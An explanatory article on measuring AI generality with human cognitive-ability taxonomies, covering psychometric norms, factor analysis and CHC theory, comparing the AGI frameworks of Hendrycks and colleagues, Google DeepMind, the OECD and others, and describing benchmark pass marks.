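# Scoring AI generality with taxonomies of human cognitive abilities

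## What ability tests measure in people, and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

Scoring AI generality with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities means testing an AI system on each ability in a list that psychologists drew up for people, then comparing its results with human results. Researchers use the method to estimate how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with the range of a human mind. The best-known version, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), splits general intelligence into ten domains and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% stands for AGI. Other groups, including Google DeepMind, have since proposed their own lists.

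Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a three-level classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from correlations among test scores. The theory draws on a century of testing people, and its terms are hard to follow without knowing roughly how the tests work.

### Norms and percentiles

A raw score on an ability test means little by itself. If a woman listens to lists of digits and correctly repeats 24 of the lists backwards, nobody can call that good or bad without knowing how other people do. Test publishers therefore give a new test to a large sample that resembles some wider population and tabulate the results. The tabulated results are the test's norms, and the people in the sample are the reference population.

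A percentile is the share of the reference population that scored lower, so someone at the 84th percentile did better than 84% of it. (This differs from the percentage of correct answers. On an easy test a person can get 90% of the questions right and still sit at the 20th percentile.) Intelligence tests more often report a standard score, which gives the distance from the average in units of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. By convention the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points:

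standard score = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average) ÷ standard deviation

If the reference population averages 20 lists with a standard deviation of 4, the woman's 24 gives her a standard score of 115. On a bell curve that is the 84th percentile.

Both numbers change with the reference population, even when the person's answers stay the same. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* (Kaufman, 2021) gives an example from the Wechsler scales, a standard set of adult intelligence tests. When researchers scored adults aged 75 to 90 against young adults, the older group's average standard scores for reasoning and speed were between the mid-60s and the low 80s, or roughly the 1st to 12th percentile on a bell curve. Scored against people their own age, the same adults would average 100 by definition.

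### People who do well on one test tend to do well on others

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared people's results on several ability tests and noticed that those who did well on one tended to do well on the rest. Later researchers have found this pattern so regularly that they named it the positive manifold.

The correlation coefficient is the usual measure of how closely scores on two tests are related. It runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (one score determines the other exactly). Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a review for the OECD, gives the example of the OECD's PISA tests of school pupils, where scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving correlate at 0.8 to 0.9.

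Spearman explained the correlations between test scores by a single general ability, which psychologists now call *g*, but the correlations alone do not prove him right. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that every test draws on a large sample of small mental "bonds". Any two tests would then share some bonds, so their scores would correlate even without a general ability. Network models of intelligence continue his idea today.

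### How factor analysis turns correlations into abilities

Although the correlations are nearly all positive, some are much stronger than others, and psychologists use the differences to sort tests into kinds. Take four invented tests and give all of them to the same thousand people. Two are vocabulary tests (defining words, choosing synonyms) and two are memory tests (repeating digits, repeating lists of words). The correlations might come out like this:

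| | Defining words | Choosing synonyms | Repeating digits | Repeating words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defining words** | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| **Choosing synonyms** | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| **Repeating digits** | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| **Repeating words** | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The vocabulary tests correlate strongly with each other (0.72) and the memory tests fairly strongly with each other (0.48), but no vocabulary test correlates above 0.36 with a memory test. These two clusters are easy to see, but clusters among fifty tests would not be, so researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores in terms of a few underlying dimensions, called factors.

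The analyst assumes that each score, once standardised, has two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is the strength of the link between the test and the factor, and the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to that test, including luck on the day. Under this assumption, two tests of the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 for the vocabulary tests give 0.72, as in the table, and loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 for the memory tests give 0.48. For a pair of tests from different clusters, the analyst also multiplies by the correlation between the two factors. If that correlation is 0.5, defining words and repeating digits should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the other three pairs also match the table. Four loadings and one correlation between factors therefore reproduce all six correlations. Real data never fit this neatly,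 and analysts often disagree about how many factors to keep.

The calculation produces only loadings. A psychologist looks at what the first two tests have in common and labels the column "vocabulary", and from then on people speak of vocabulary as an ability. The result also depends on which tests the researchers included. Without the two memory tests, no memory factor would have appeared, and Kyllonen cites the psychologist Wendy Johnson for the general point that factor analysis can only return what researchers put into it. According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, tests sometimes cluster because they share their material (words, numbers, pictures) and sometimes because they call for the same operation, such as memorising or reasoning. A test of memory for words could therefore cluster with other word tests or with other memory tests.

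In the invented example the two factors correlate at 0.5, so people with large vocabularies also tend to have good memories. An analyst can factor-analyse the correlations among factors, just as with tests. A single higher factor that correlates at about 0.71 with each would account for the 0.5, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. Repeating this step on real test batteries produces a hierarchy with many specific abilities at the bottom and *g* at the top. Kyllonen estimates that *g* accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any given test.

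### From fluid and crystallized intelligence to CHC theory

In the 1930s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to college students and found seven "primary mental abilities" where Spearman had found one. Thurstone's seven were verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Later analysts showed that the two results are compatible, since a hierarchy can include both a general factor and narrower ones beneath it.

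Raymond Cattell replaced his mentor Spearman's single general ability with two. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to solve problems that are new to the person. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has gained from schooling and culture. The two age differently, which is much of the reason for treating them as separate. In the Wechsler data that Kaufman reviews, the ability to solve new problems at speed peaks in the late 20s and falls by about five IQ points a decade from the mid-40s, whereas knowledge keeps growing until about 60 once researchers adjust for education. Kaufman warns that the two Wechsler scores behind this comparison are crude mixtures of several abilities, so the curves show the contrast only roughly. Cattell's student John Horn reached a similar view and, over several decades, extended it to eight broad abilities based on some 80 narrower ones.

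For his book *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John B. Carroll re-analysed 460 datasets that other researchers had gathered over almost a century, using a version of the same procedure on each. He then compared the content of the tests to decide which factors from different studies were the same, a step that rests, in Kyllonen's words, on "informed but subjective judgements". Carroll ended up with three levels of abilities, which he called strata, with eight broad abilities on the middle one. Most of the eight closely matched abilities on Horn's list.

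The merger of the two models owes a good deal to commercial test publishing. Kevin McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, recounts the history in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023). In March 1986 Horn and Carroll met in Dallas with Richard Woodcock, co-author of the Woodcock–Johnson tests, and the next edition of those tests followed the Cattell–Horn list. McGrew combined the Cattell–Horn and Carroll models into one framework, which *Giftedness* dates to 1997. Two years later Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint name, mainly so that the teams working on two test batteries could discuss their shared model with each other.

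Neither Horn nor Carroll had agreed to a joint theory. Horn regarded *g* as a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might well reflect something biological, though he admitted more than once that it could be a mathematical artifact. Both were soon annoyed that the new CHC label suggested a consensus, and McGrew now recommends the plural "CHC theories".

### The three levels and the broad abilities

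CHC theory places *g* on the top level, though a reader who sides with Horn can ignore it. The middle level holds the broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning or visual processing. The bottom level holds the narrow abilities, more than 80 of them according to *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*. Fluid reasoning, for example, covers induction (working out a rule from cases), general sequential reasoning (drawing conclusions step by step from given premises) and quantitative reasoning.

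The number of broad abilities has grown since Carroll listed eight. Kaufman describes a recent version with 17, three of them unconfirmed, and psychologists disagree over how many the data support. Some of the growth comes from splitting abilities. Earlier versions of CHC theory had one ability for storing things in long-term memory and retrieving them, while newer ones separate learning efficiency from retrieval fluency. Most of the rest comes from adding movement and sensory abilities that Carroll had considered outside his subject.

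In the list below, "WJ" marks a test from the Woodcock–Johnson batteries as Kyllonen describes them. Those batteries have no tests of touch, body position or smell. The unmarked tasks are typical examples.

| Broad ability (code) | What it means | Example test |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension–knowledge (Gc) | Knowledge and language that a person has acquired; crystallized intelligence | Picture Vocabulary: name familiar and unfamiliar objects (WJ) |
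| Domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Specialised knowledge of a field | Answer questions on mechanics |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Understanding and producing written language | Read a passage and answer questions on it |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematics that a person has learned | Solve school algebra problems |
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving new problems that learned methods do not settle | Number Series: fill the gap in 2, 4, ?, 8, 10 (WJ) |
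| Short-term working memory (Gwm) | Holding information in mind and working on it | Numbers Reversed: repeat digits backwards (WJ) |
| Learning efficiency (Gl) | Storing new information for later use | Memory for Names: learn the names of unfamiliar cartoon characters, with a delayed version 30 minutes to 8 days later (WJ) |
| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Calling up stored ideas and words quickly | Retrieval Fluency: list as many members of a category as possible in one minute (WJ) |
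| Visual processing (Gv) | Perceiving shapes and transforming them mentally | Block Rotation: find the same design in a turned position (WJ) |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and working with them | Sound Blending: hear separate speech sounds and say the word (WJ) |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing easy mental tasks quickly | Visual Matching: circle the two identical numbers in each row, against the clock (WJ) |
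| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Responding fast to a signal | Press the button that matches whichever light comes on |
| Psychomotor speed (Gps) | Moving fast | Tap a finger as quickly as possible |
| Psychomotor abilities (Gp) | Controlling and coordinating movement | Keep a pointer on a moving target |
| Tactile abilities (Gh) | Telling things apart by touch | Identify a shape by feel, blindfolded |
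| Kinesthetic abilities (Gk) | Sensing the position and movement of one's own body | With eyes shut, return an arm to an earlier position |
| Olfactory abilities (Go) | Recognising and distinguishing smells | Choose the right name for a smell |

### A summary of differences among people

These correlations and factors describe how people differ from one another. If everyone in the invented sample scored ten points higher on repeating digits, the correlations in the table would stay the same. A test on which everyone got the same score would not correlate with any other test or contribute to any factor, however much mental work it took. Almost any adult can tell a face from a chair, so nearly everyone would get full marks on a test of that skill, and factor analysis would miss an essential ability.

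The theory also classifies abilities more than it explains them. Researchers use it to sort tests into kinds, but, as *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* points out, it does not explain why a skill such as mathematics develops. For the general factor, McGrew similarly distinguishes psychometric *g*, the largest single factor that statistics can extract from a collection of tests, from theoretical *g*, which would be whatever mechanism in the brain produces it. Nobody has yet identified such a mechanism.

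### Why AI researchers turned to the theory

AI researchers came to this literature without an agreed definition of "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues describe the term as a constantly moving goalpost, because people revise the criteria each time a system masters a task that had seemed to require human intelligence. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, traces the problem to the words "intelligence" and "generality", neither of which is defined rigorously enough for researchers to know what to measure.

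Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. The definition does not specify which abilities count or how to test them. CHC theory offered a list of abilities, with decades of tests for much of it, and the developers of almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests had already moved towards the theory. Kyllonen had earlier recommended its broad abilities as a useful level for assessing AI and robots, partly because such a framework helps evaluators justify the tasks they select. McGrew, who had spent much of his career on the theory, joined Hendrycks as a co-author. The group adapted the list into ten equally weighted domains and left out touch and motor skills because it wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators.

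## Choosing a list of abilities: the main frameworks compared

CHC theory has more broad abilities than Hendrycks and colleagues wanted and lacks some that AI researchers care about, so they had to select, merge and add abilities. Other groups started from different parts of psychology, and their lists only partly overlap with this one. The choice of list affects the result, because scores can't reflect a weakness in an ability the list leaves out, and an area that fills three of ten places counts for more than an area that fills one.

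### Ten domains adapted from CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues gave their domains plain names. The codes in brackets below mark the CHC broad abilities that each domain matches most closely.

- General Knowledge (Gc): facts that most well-educated people have met, covering common sense, science, social science, history and culture.
- Reading and Writing Ability (Grw): everything from recognising letters to understanding documents, writing clearly and correcting English usage.
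- Mathematical Ability (Gq): arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.
- On-the-Spot Reasoning (Gf): solving problems that learned habits do not settle, through deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning and adaptation.
- Working Memory (Gwm): holding text, sounds and images in mind and working on them.
- Long-Term Memory Storage (Gl): taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it, whether as links between items, the gist of a story or exact wording.
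- Long-Term Memory Retrieval (Gr): calling up stored ideas and words quickly, without making facts up.
- Visual Processing (Gv): recognising, scanning, reasoning about and generating images and video.
- Auditory Processing (Ga): telling speech sounds apart, transcribing speech, following rhythm, judging music and speaking in a natural voice.
- Speed (Gs and Gt, with a little of Gps): reading, writing, searching, comparing and calculating fast, reacting to signals and moving a mouse pointer.

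Apart from bodily abilities, the main CHC ability missing here is domain-specific knowledge (Gkn). Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to describe what one well-educated person can often do, not the combined expertise of all such people, and they leave economically valuable specialist know-how out of the score. They also keep mathematics in one domain, whereas CHC theory puts quantitative reasoning under fluid reasoning.

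Hendrycks and colleagues start from CHC partly because of its standing among test developers and partly because a system can often complete a broad task by using a strength that hides a weakness, which makes success on the task poor evidence of the underlying abilities. Psychologists have spent decades making tests that isolate one ability at a time, and they want to use such tests on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the isolation is imperfect. Many of their tests still measure several abilities at once, since understanding a film takes sight, hearing and working memory, and answering a question about somebody's beliefs takes general knowledge as well as reasoning.

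### Where the list departs from CHC theory

Several abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list have no close counterpart in CHC theory. One is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know, and how this differs from what one knows oneself. In one sample question, Mary takes a can of Pringles to the cashier, and the system has to judge whether she is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. CHC theory has no broad ability for social understanding, so theory of mind had no obvious place, and Hendrycks and colleagues put it under On-the-Spot Reasoning, next to deduction and induction. They count cognitive empathy as common sense under General Knowledge, and recognising emotion in a face as part of captioning images under Visual Processing.

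Planning and adaptation are also added to fluid reasoning. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule and are told only whether each choice was right. Neuropsychologists usually treat it as a test of executive functions, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal.

Hendrycks and colleagues place hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts, under Long-Term Memory Retrieval. In CHC theory, retrieval means fluency. They keep the fluency tests and add a measure of precision. Their example question is about the key strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that he never campaigned there. Psychologists' tests of retrieval did not measure this kind of error, probably because healthy adults rarely invent memories on the scale that language models do.

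Hendrycks and colleagues add generating images and short videos to the theory's visual processing, and test this with requests such as a picture of a golden retriever playing in a park. Their auditory domain also includes the quality of a system's synthetic voice.

The century of factor analysis behind CHC theory does not support these additions, because nobody derived them from correlations among people's test scores. Hallucination shares a domain with word fluency, for example, because Hendrycks and colleagues judged that the best place for it. Each addition still looks sensible on its own, and a designer of AI tests would want most of them.

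### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

A group at Google DeepMind set out to build a broader list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue that existing frameworks, among which they cite the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition. They propose ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic, in the sense that other abilities build on them:

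- Perception: taking in and processing sensory information. For AI systems this includes text as well as sight and hearing.
- Generation: producing outputs such as speech, text, movements and computer commands.
- Attention: concentrating limited resources on particular stimuli, thoughts or parts of a task. It includes shutting out distractions and noticing unexpected changes.
- Learning: gaining knowledge, skills or understanding from experience, study or instruction.
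- Memory: storing information over time and retrieving it. The information may be facts, events, skills or intentions, and forgetting what is out of date counts as part of the ability.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions by logical principles, including deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation.
- Metacognition: knowing about one's own cognitive processes, monitoring them and controlling them, for example by judging how likely an answer is to be right.
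- Executive functions: the abilities behind goal-directed behaviour, such as planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between ways of thinking.

Burnell and colleagues add two composite faculties, each of which draws on several basic ones at once:

- Problem solving: finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains, from mathematics and coding to scientific discovery.
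- Social cognition: interpreting social information and responding appropriately. It includes theory of mind, reading social cues, cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception.

Problem solving is the easier of the two composite abilities to break down. A system has to understand the problem (perception), retrieve relevant knowledge (memory), divide the task and plan the steps (executive functions), and carry them out (reasoning and generation). It could do well on separate tests of each step and still fail to combine them, so Burnell and colleagues also want tests of the combination.

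The line between basic and composite faculties is less clear in the detailed taxonomy. Working memory comes under executive functions, a basic faculty, but Burnell and colleagues describe it as a coordination of memory, attention and sometimes reasoning, which would make it composite. They also mention that other researchers often count the control of attention as an executive function, and that learning and memory may be hard to test separately. They suggest telling learning and memory apart by how a system fails. Forgetting something it had learned is a failure of memory, and being unable to update a fact it can recall is a failure of learning.

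### How DeepMind arrived at its list

Burnell and colleagues drew on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models of the mind instead of using a factor model. Such evidence can separate abilities that correlations among test scores do not. In 1980, for example, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a new skill, so memory for how to do something must be at least partly distinct from memory for facts. Burnell and colleagues similarly divided visual perception into a low level (detecting edges, colour and motion) and a high level (recognising objects and understanding scenes), because brain damage can impair one and spare the other.

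The drawback of this breadth is that the method has no statistical criterion for how many faculties exist or where one ends and the next begins. Psychologists who use factor analysis also disagree about the number of factors, but they can use correlations as evidence. Burnell and colleagues present the ten faculties as a hypothesis about what a highly general system needs and call the taxonomy a starting point. They add that researchers still have to show what a weakness in each faculty would mean in practice. A system with poor planning would plausibly struggle with long tasks, but so far that is mostly a theoretical expectation.

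DeepMind's taxonomy covers what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues therefore avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term, because that division refers to mechanisms in the human brain that an AI system may not share. Hendrycks and colleagues keep a version of the division, with separate domains for working memory and long-term storage. A system that kept track of three weeks of conversation by rereading the whole transcript each time might do well on DeepMind's memory faculty but score zero for long-term storage in the AGI Score.

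The two groups also differ in how they treat abilities that people lack. People read with their eyes or fingers, but a language model receives text directly as tokens, which are short pieces of text. Burnell and colleagues include this text perception in their taxonomy and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. They class native image generation (producing images directly, rather than drawing them by hand) with LiDAR (sensing distance by laser) as something that AI systems can do and humans cannot, and they leave such abilities to future versions of the taxonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues count image generation towards AGI, so a system would score below 100% if it lacked this ability, even though Burnell and colleagues hold that no human has it.

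### Two lists from panels of experts

The OECD, for which Kyllonen wrote the review of ability taxonomies, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They consist of nine scales with five levels each: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. The OECD made them for policymakers who need to compare AI with the abilities people use at work and in education. This is probably why handling objects and creativity have their own scales while attention and processing speed do not.

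An older proposal, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, came out of a workshop of AGI researchers and was published in *AI Magazine* in 2012 by Sam Adams and eleven co-authors. It names 14 areas: perception, actuation (acting on the physical world), memory, learning, reasoning, planning, attention, motivation, emotion, modelling of self and other, social interaction, communication, quantitative skills, and building or creation. It is the only list discussed here with separate headings for motivation and emotion. The grouping is based on agreement among the researchers, not on test data. Even so, DeepMind's 2026 list is closer to this one than to the CHC-based list, perhaps because DeepMind and the workshop researchers both asked what a mind needs to act in the world, whereas the CHC theorists asked how people differ on tests.

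### A shorter CHC list for a different purpose

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) uses CHC theory for a different purpose, to assess a program's cognitive plausibility, meaning how far it can help to explain human thought. The assessment uses the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Lieto introduced in 2021. One of the grid's three dimensions is generality, the range of tasks a program can perform. The other two compare the program's mechanisms with psychological theories and its performance with that of people.

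To assess generality, Donvito and Lieto use five domains drawn from CHC theory: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, language and verbal knowledge, and sensory/motor abilities. The language domain combines comprehension–knowledge, auditory processing, and reading and writing. They call the sensory/motor domain an "ad hoc supercategory" of vision, smell, touch, coordination and body sense. Visual processing therefore counts twice, as its own domain and as part of the sensory/motor domain.

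Sensory/motor abilities make up half of the generality score, because Donvito and Lieto accept the view that thinking is rooted in perception and action. A program that fully covered the four cognitive domains but had no senses or body would score 0.5 out of 1. Donvito and Lieto also try weighting all five domains equally, which would give the same program a score of 0.8.

They leave out working memory, long-term memory and processing speed on the grounds that the performance dimension will capture them. It does capture speed, though in an unusual sense. The version of the grid in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) rewards a system for taking about as long as people do, so a system loses marks for being faster as well as for being slower. Under its formula, a system that needs a tenth of the human time gets about 0.53 out of 1 on that measure, roughly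 the same as one that takes twice as long. The justification is harder to follow for memory, because the performance dimension consists of accuracy, patterns of error and response time, and none of these measures memory unless the chosen tasks happen to depend on it.

Da Pelo and colleagues use the same five domains to examine claims about Centaur, a language model that other researchers fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur's developers see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition because it predicts people's behaviour so well. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that predicting a choice does not show that the model reaches it as a person would. They say that wide generality should not make up for missing mechanisms, whereas DeepMind's taxonomy deliberately ignores mechanisms. They disagree because someone who wants to know whether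 a system can do a job may not care how it does it, but a psychologist trying to explain human thought has to.

### The lists side by side

The table shows the heading under which each framework places an ability. A dash means the framework has no heading for it. The last column also applies to Da Pelo and colleagues.

| Ability | CHC theory | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD indicators | 2012 proposal | Donvito and Lieto |
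|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired knowledge | Gc, Gkn | General Knowledge | Memory | Knowledge, learning and memory | Memory | Language and verbal knowledge |
| Reading and writing | Grw | Reading and Writing Ability | Perception; generation | Language | Communication | Language and verbal knowledge |
| Mathematics | Gq | Mathematical Ability | Reasoning; problem solving | – | Quantitative skills | Quantitative knowledge |
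| Reasoning about new problems | Gf | On-the-Spot Reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving | Problem solving | Reasoning | Fluid reasoning |
| Holding, storing and retrieving information | Gwm, Gl, Gr | Working Memory; Long-Term Memory Storage; Long-Term Memory Retrieval | Learning; memory; executive functions | Knowledge, learning and memory | Learning; memory | – |
| Sight | Gv | Visual Processing | Perception | Vision | Perception | Visual processing; sensory/motor |
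| Hearing | Ga | Auditory Processing | Perception | – | Perception | Language and verbal knowledge |
| Speed | Gs, Gt | Speed | – (measured separately) | – | – | – (part of performance) |
| Movement | Gp, Gps | – (mouse pointer only, under Speed) | Generation | Manipulation; robotic intelligence | Actuation | Sensory/motor |
| Attention | – | – | Attention | – | Attention | – |
| Metacognition | – | – | Metacognition | Metacognition and critical thinking | Modelling of self and other | – |
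| Social understanding | – | Split among three domains | Social cognition | Social interaction | Social interaction; modelling of self and other | – |
| Creativity | – | – | – | Creativity | Building or creation | – |

Three of the ten abilities on the CHC-based list by Hendrycks and colleagues are knowledge, literacy and mathematics. Language models learn these readily from large amounts of text, and GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points on them. DeepMind's list treats these abilities as parts of several faculties, and includes attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition as separate faculties. Two evaluators who agree on every test result could therefore give the same model quite different profiles.

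Hendrycks and colleagues mention attention in defining two of their domains, On-the-Spot Reasoning (the flexible control of attention) and Working Memory (keeping information in active attention). But they do not separately test whether a system can stay focused for a long time or notice something it was not looking for. A system meant to monitor a power station's instruments could get full marks in both domains and still miss an alarm it had not been told to check.

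The hallucination test comes closest to covering metacognition. A model that rejects the question about Napoleon's South African campaign has, in effect, avoided claiming knowledge it does not have. DeepMind's metacognition faculty also covers whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, whether it notices its own mistakes and whether it knows where a piece of information came from. A model could invent few facts and still be badly calibrated, for example by expressing the same confidence in everything it says.

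The frameworks differ most in scope on social ability. Hendrycks and colleagues test the understanding of other people, through theory of mind, empathy and facial expressions. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind add acting on that understanding, including the ability to persuade and deceive, which they note could be harmful depending on the context. Their list separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, so an honest system could in principle score well on deception. In practice, training a model to refuse to deceive anyone makes the ability difficult to test.

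Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten domains. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind leave it out of their ten faculties, reasoning that it is only partly cognitive because it also depends on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring speed across all the faculties instead. They also leave out creativity, because researchers commonly define a creative product as one that is both new and good, and judgements of what is good are subjective and vary by field. Their taxonomy covers some of what creativity requires, such as flexible thinking and wide knowledge, under other headings.

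A longer list is also harder to use. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the taxonomy in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they named five of its ten faculties where the shortage of good tests for AI was greatest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests to fill the gap. CHC theory has decades of tests for most of its list, but no separate entry for four of those five faculties.

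### The dispute over CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and Donvito and Lieto describe it similarly. Psychologists are more divided about it. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to two 2019 discussions of its strengths and limits, one by Wasserman and one by Canivez and Youngstrom, both from a special issue of *Applied Measurement in Education* that examined the theory critically.

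McGill and Dombrowski (2019), writing in the same issue, accept that CHC is the blueprint for modern ability tests and that publishers keep adding scores to match it. But they point out that independent researchers increasingly question whether many of the tests fit the theory. A publisher may design a test to measure seven broad abilities, while outside researchers analysing the same data may find fewer. The disagreement is usually about how many factors to keep.

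Critics also object that the theory has developed too closely alongside one product, the Woodcock–Johnson tests. If test authors write tasks to fit the CHC abilities, and researchers then cite the factors in those tests as evidence for CHC, the evidence is partly circular. Critics also say that the theory explains little and makes no predictions that data could refute. The revisions since 1997 strengthen the complaint about predictions, because a taxonomy that gains or splits an ability whenever new results arrive is hard to prove wrong.

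Critics also question how much the broad abilities add to *g*. The average correlation between broad abilities is around 0.6. If most of the reliable information in a test is about general ability, the remaining differences between one person's scores may be too small and unstable to interpret. Critics therefore doubt that clinicians should diagnose people from the high and low scores in their profiles, though some say research into the underlying theory is still worthwhile.

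Defenders answer the charge of circularity with evidence from tests that were not designed around the theory. Timothy Keith and Matthew Reynolds, whose 2010 review Hendrycks and colleagues cite, reviewed factor analyses of individually administered intelligence tests and concluded that CHC explained the factors in most of them well, including in older tests. They thought analyses that combined several test batteries were especially useful, since a factor that appears across tests from different publishers is unlikely to be an artefact of one. Donvito and Lieto regard it as a virtue of the theory that researchers keep reorganising it in response to evidence. Whether these revisions count as progress or evasion depends on whether the theory's supporters say in advance what result would make them drop an ability, and critics complain that they do not.

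Most of this dispute is about how many broad abilities exist and how distinct they are, and it has less bearing on whether people have the skills at the bottom of the hierarchy. Nobody doubts that adults can repeat digits backwards or work out a rule from examples, and a list of such skills can be a useful checklist for AI even if psychologists have grouped them wrongly. The grouping does affect scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, which gives every domain the same 10% weight. If long-term storage and retrieval were really one ability, as in earlier versions of CHC theory, a system that failed at both would lose 20 points instead of perhaps 10.

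The objection about profiles applies less clearly to AI. Critics worry about reading too much into small differences between one person's scores, but GPT-5 got full marks in two of the ten domains and none in long-term storage. DeepMind's taxonomy avoids the disputes about CHC factors, but mainly because nobody has yet collected the human data that would show whether its ten faculties are distinct.

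## Turning each ability into test tasks with pass marks

For each ability, evaluators must decide what to ask a system, how good its answers must be and how many points those answers earn. Hendrycks and colleagues make these decisions in ten appendices, one per domain. They describe the result as a specification of tasks rather than a dataset or an automatic test. Anyone can grade a system by putting questions to it, judging the answers by hand and adding up the points. For many abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues also name a benchmark, a ready-made set of questions with an answer key, and they expect graders to use better benchmarks as they appear.

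### From an ability to a set of questions

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's 10 points among narrower abilities. Each ability has a definition, example questions and usually a note on the closest CHC ability. Some entries also specify test conditions, such as having search tools off. About half of the 100 points depend on a stated pass mark.

Arithmetic, a typical entry, is worth 2 of the 10 points for Mathematical Ability. One point is for "rudimentary" arithmetic, which means evaluating expressions with numbers of up to five digits, such as 2,405 times 61. The other is for word problems. In one, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones, then buys six bags of nine blue pens and two bags of six red pens, and the system must work out that she now has 98. The system may not use a calculator or any other tool. It gets both points if it correctly answers more than 95% of GSM8K,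 a benchmark of school-level word problems like the one about Janet, and passes checks for memorisation and robustness.

### Marks that prove an ability and marks that can only rule it out

A system that reaches the mark on GSM8K and passes the checks earns the points. Many other marks are necessary but not sufficient. A system that falls short of one gets no points, but if a system reaches it, the grader still has to decide whether the system has the ability.

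To earn the 2 points for theory of mind, a system must reach the pass marks on two benchmarks. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 multiple-choice questions about what the characters in short stories believe, want and feel. Twenty graduate students split the questions and scored 85.4%, so Hendrycks and colleagues use that as the pass mark. In *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a character leaves a conversation and later rejoins it, and the system has to keep track of what that character missed. Students took this test too, and its pass mark is 87.5%.

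The table lists the main benchmark marks outside theory of mind.

| Ability (points) | Benchmark and what it asks | Mark | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (2) | GSM8K: school word problems | Over 95% | Sufficient |
| Algebra (2) | MATH, algebra part: competition problems | Over 90% | Sufficient |
| Geometry (2) | MATH, geometry part | Over 95% | Sufficient |
| Deduction (2) | LogiQA 2.0: logic puzzles | 86% | Sufficient |
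| Tracking two streams at once (1) | Dual n-back: spot when a sight or sound matches the one two steps earlier | 85% | Sufficient |
| Common sense (2) | PIQA (everyday physical know-how) and ETHICS (obvious moral judgements) | Over 85% and over 80% | Necessary |
| Understanding paragraphs (1) | CoQA, ReCoRD and LAMBADA | Over 85%, 90% and 80% | Necessary |
| Sense of location (1) | VSI-Bench and MindCube: where things are in a scene | Over 80% and over 90% | Necessary |
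| Avoiding invented facts (4) | SimpleQA: short factual questions without search | Under 5% invented answers | Necessary |
| Visual reasoning (2) | SPACE and four other benchmarks, including reading clocks and charts | Over 80% on each | Necessary |
| Transcribing speech (2 for clean audio, 2 for noisy) | LibriSpeech | Word errors under 5.83% and under 12.69% | Necessary |

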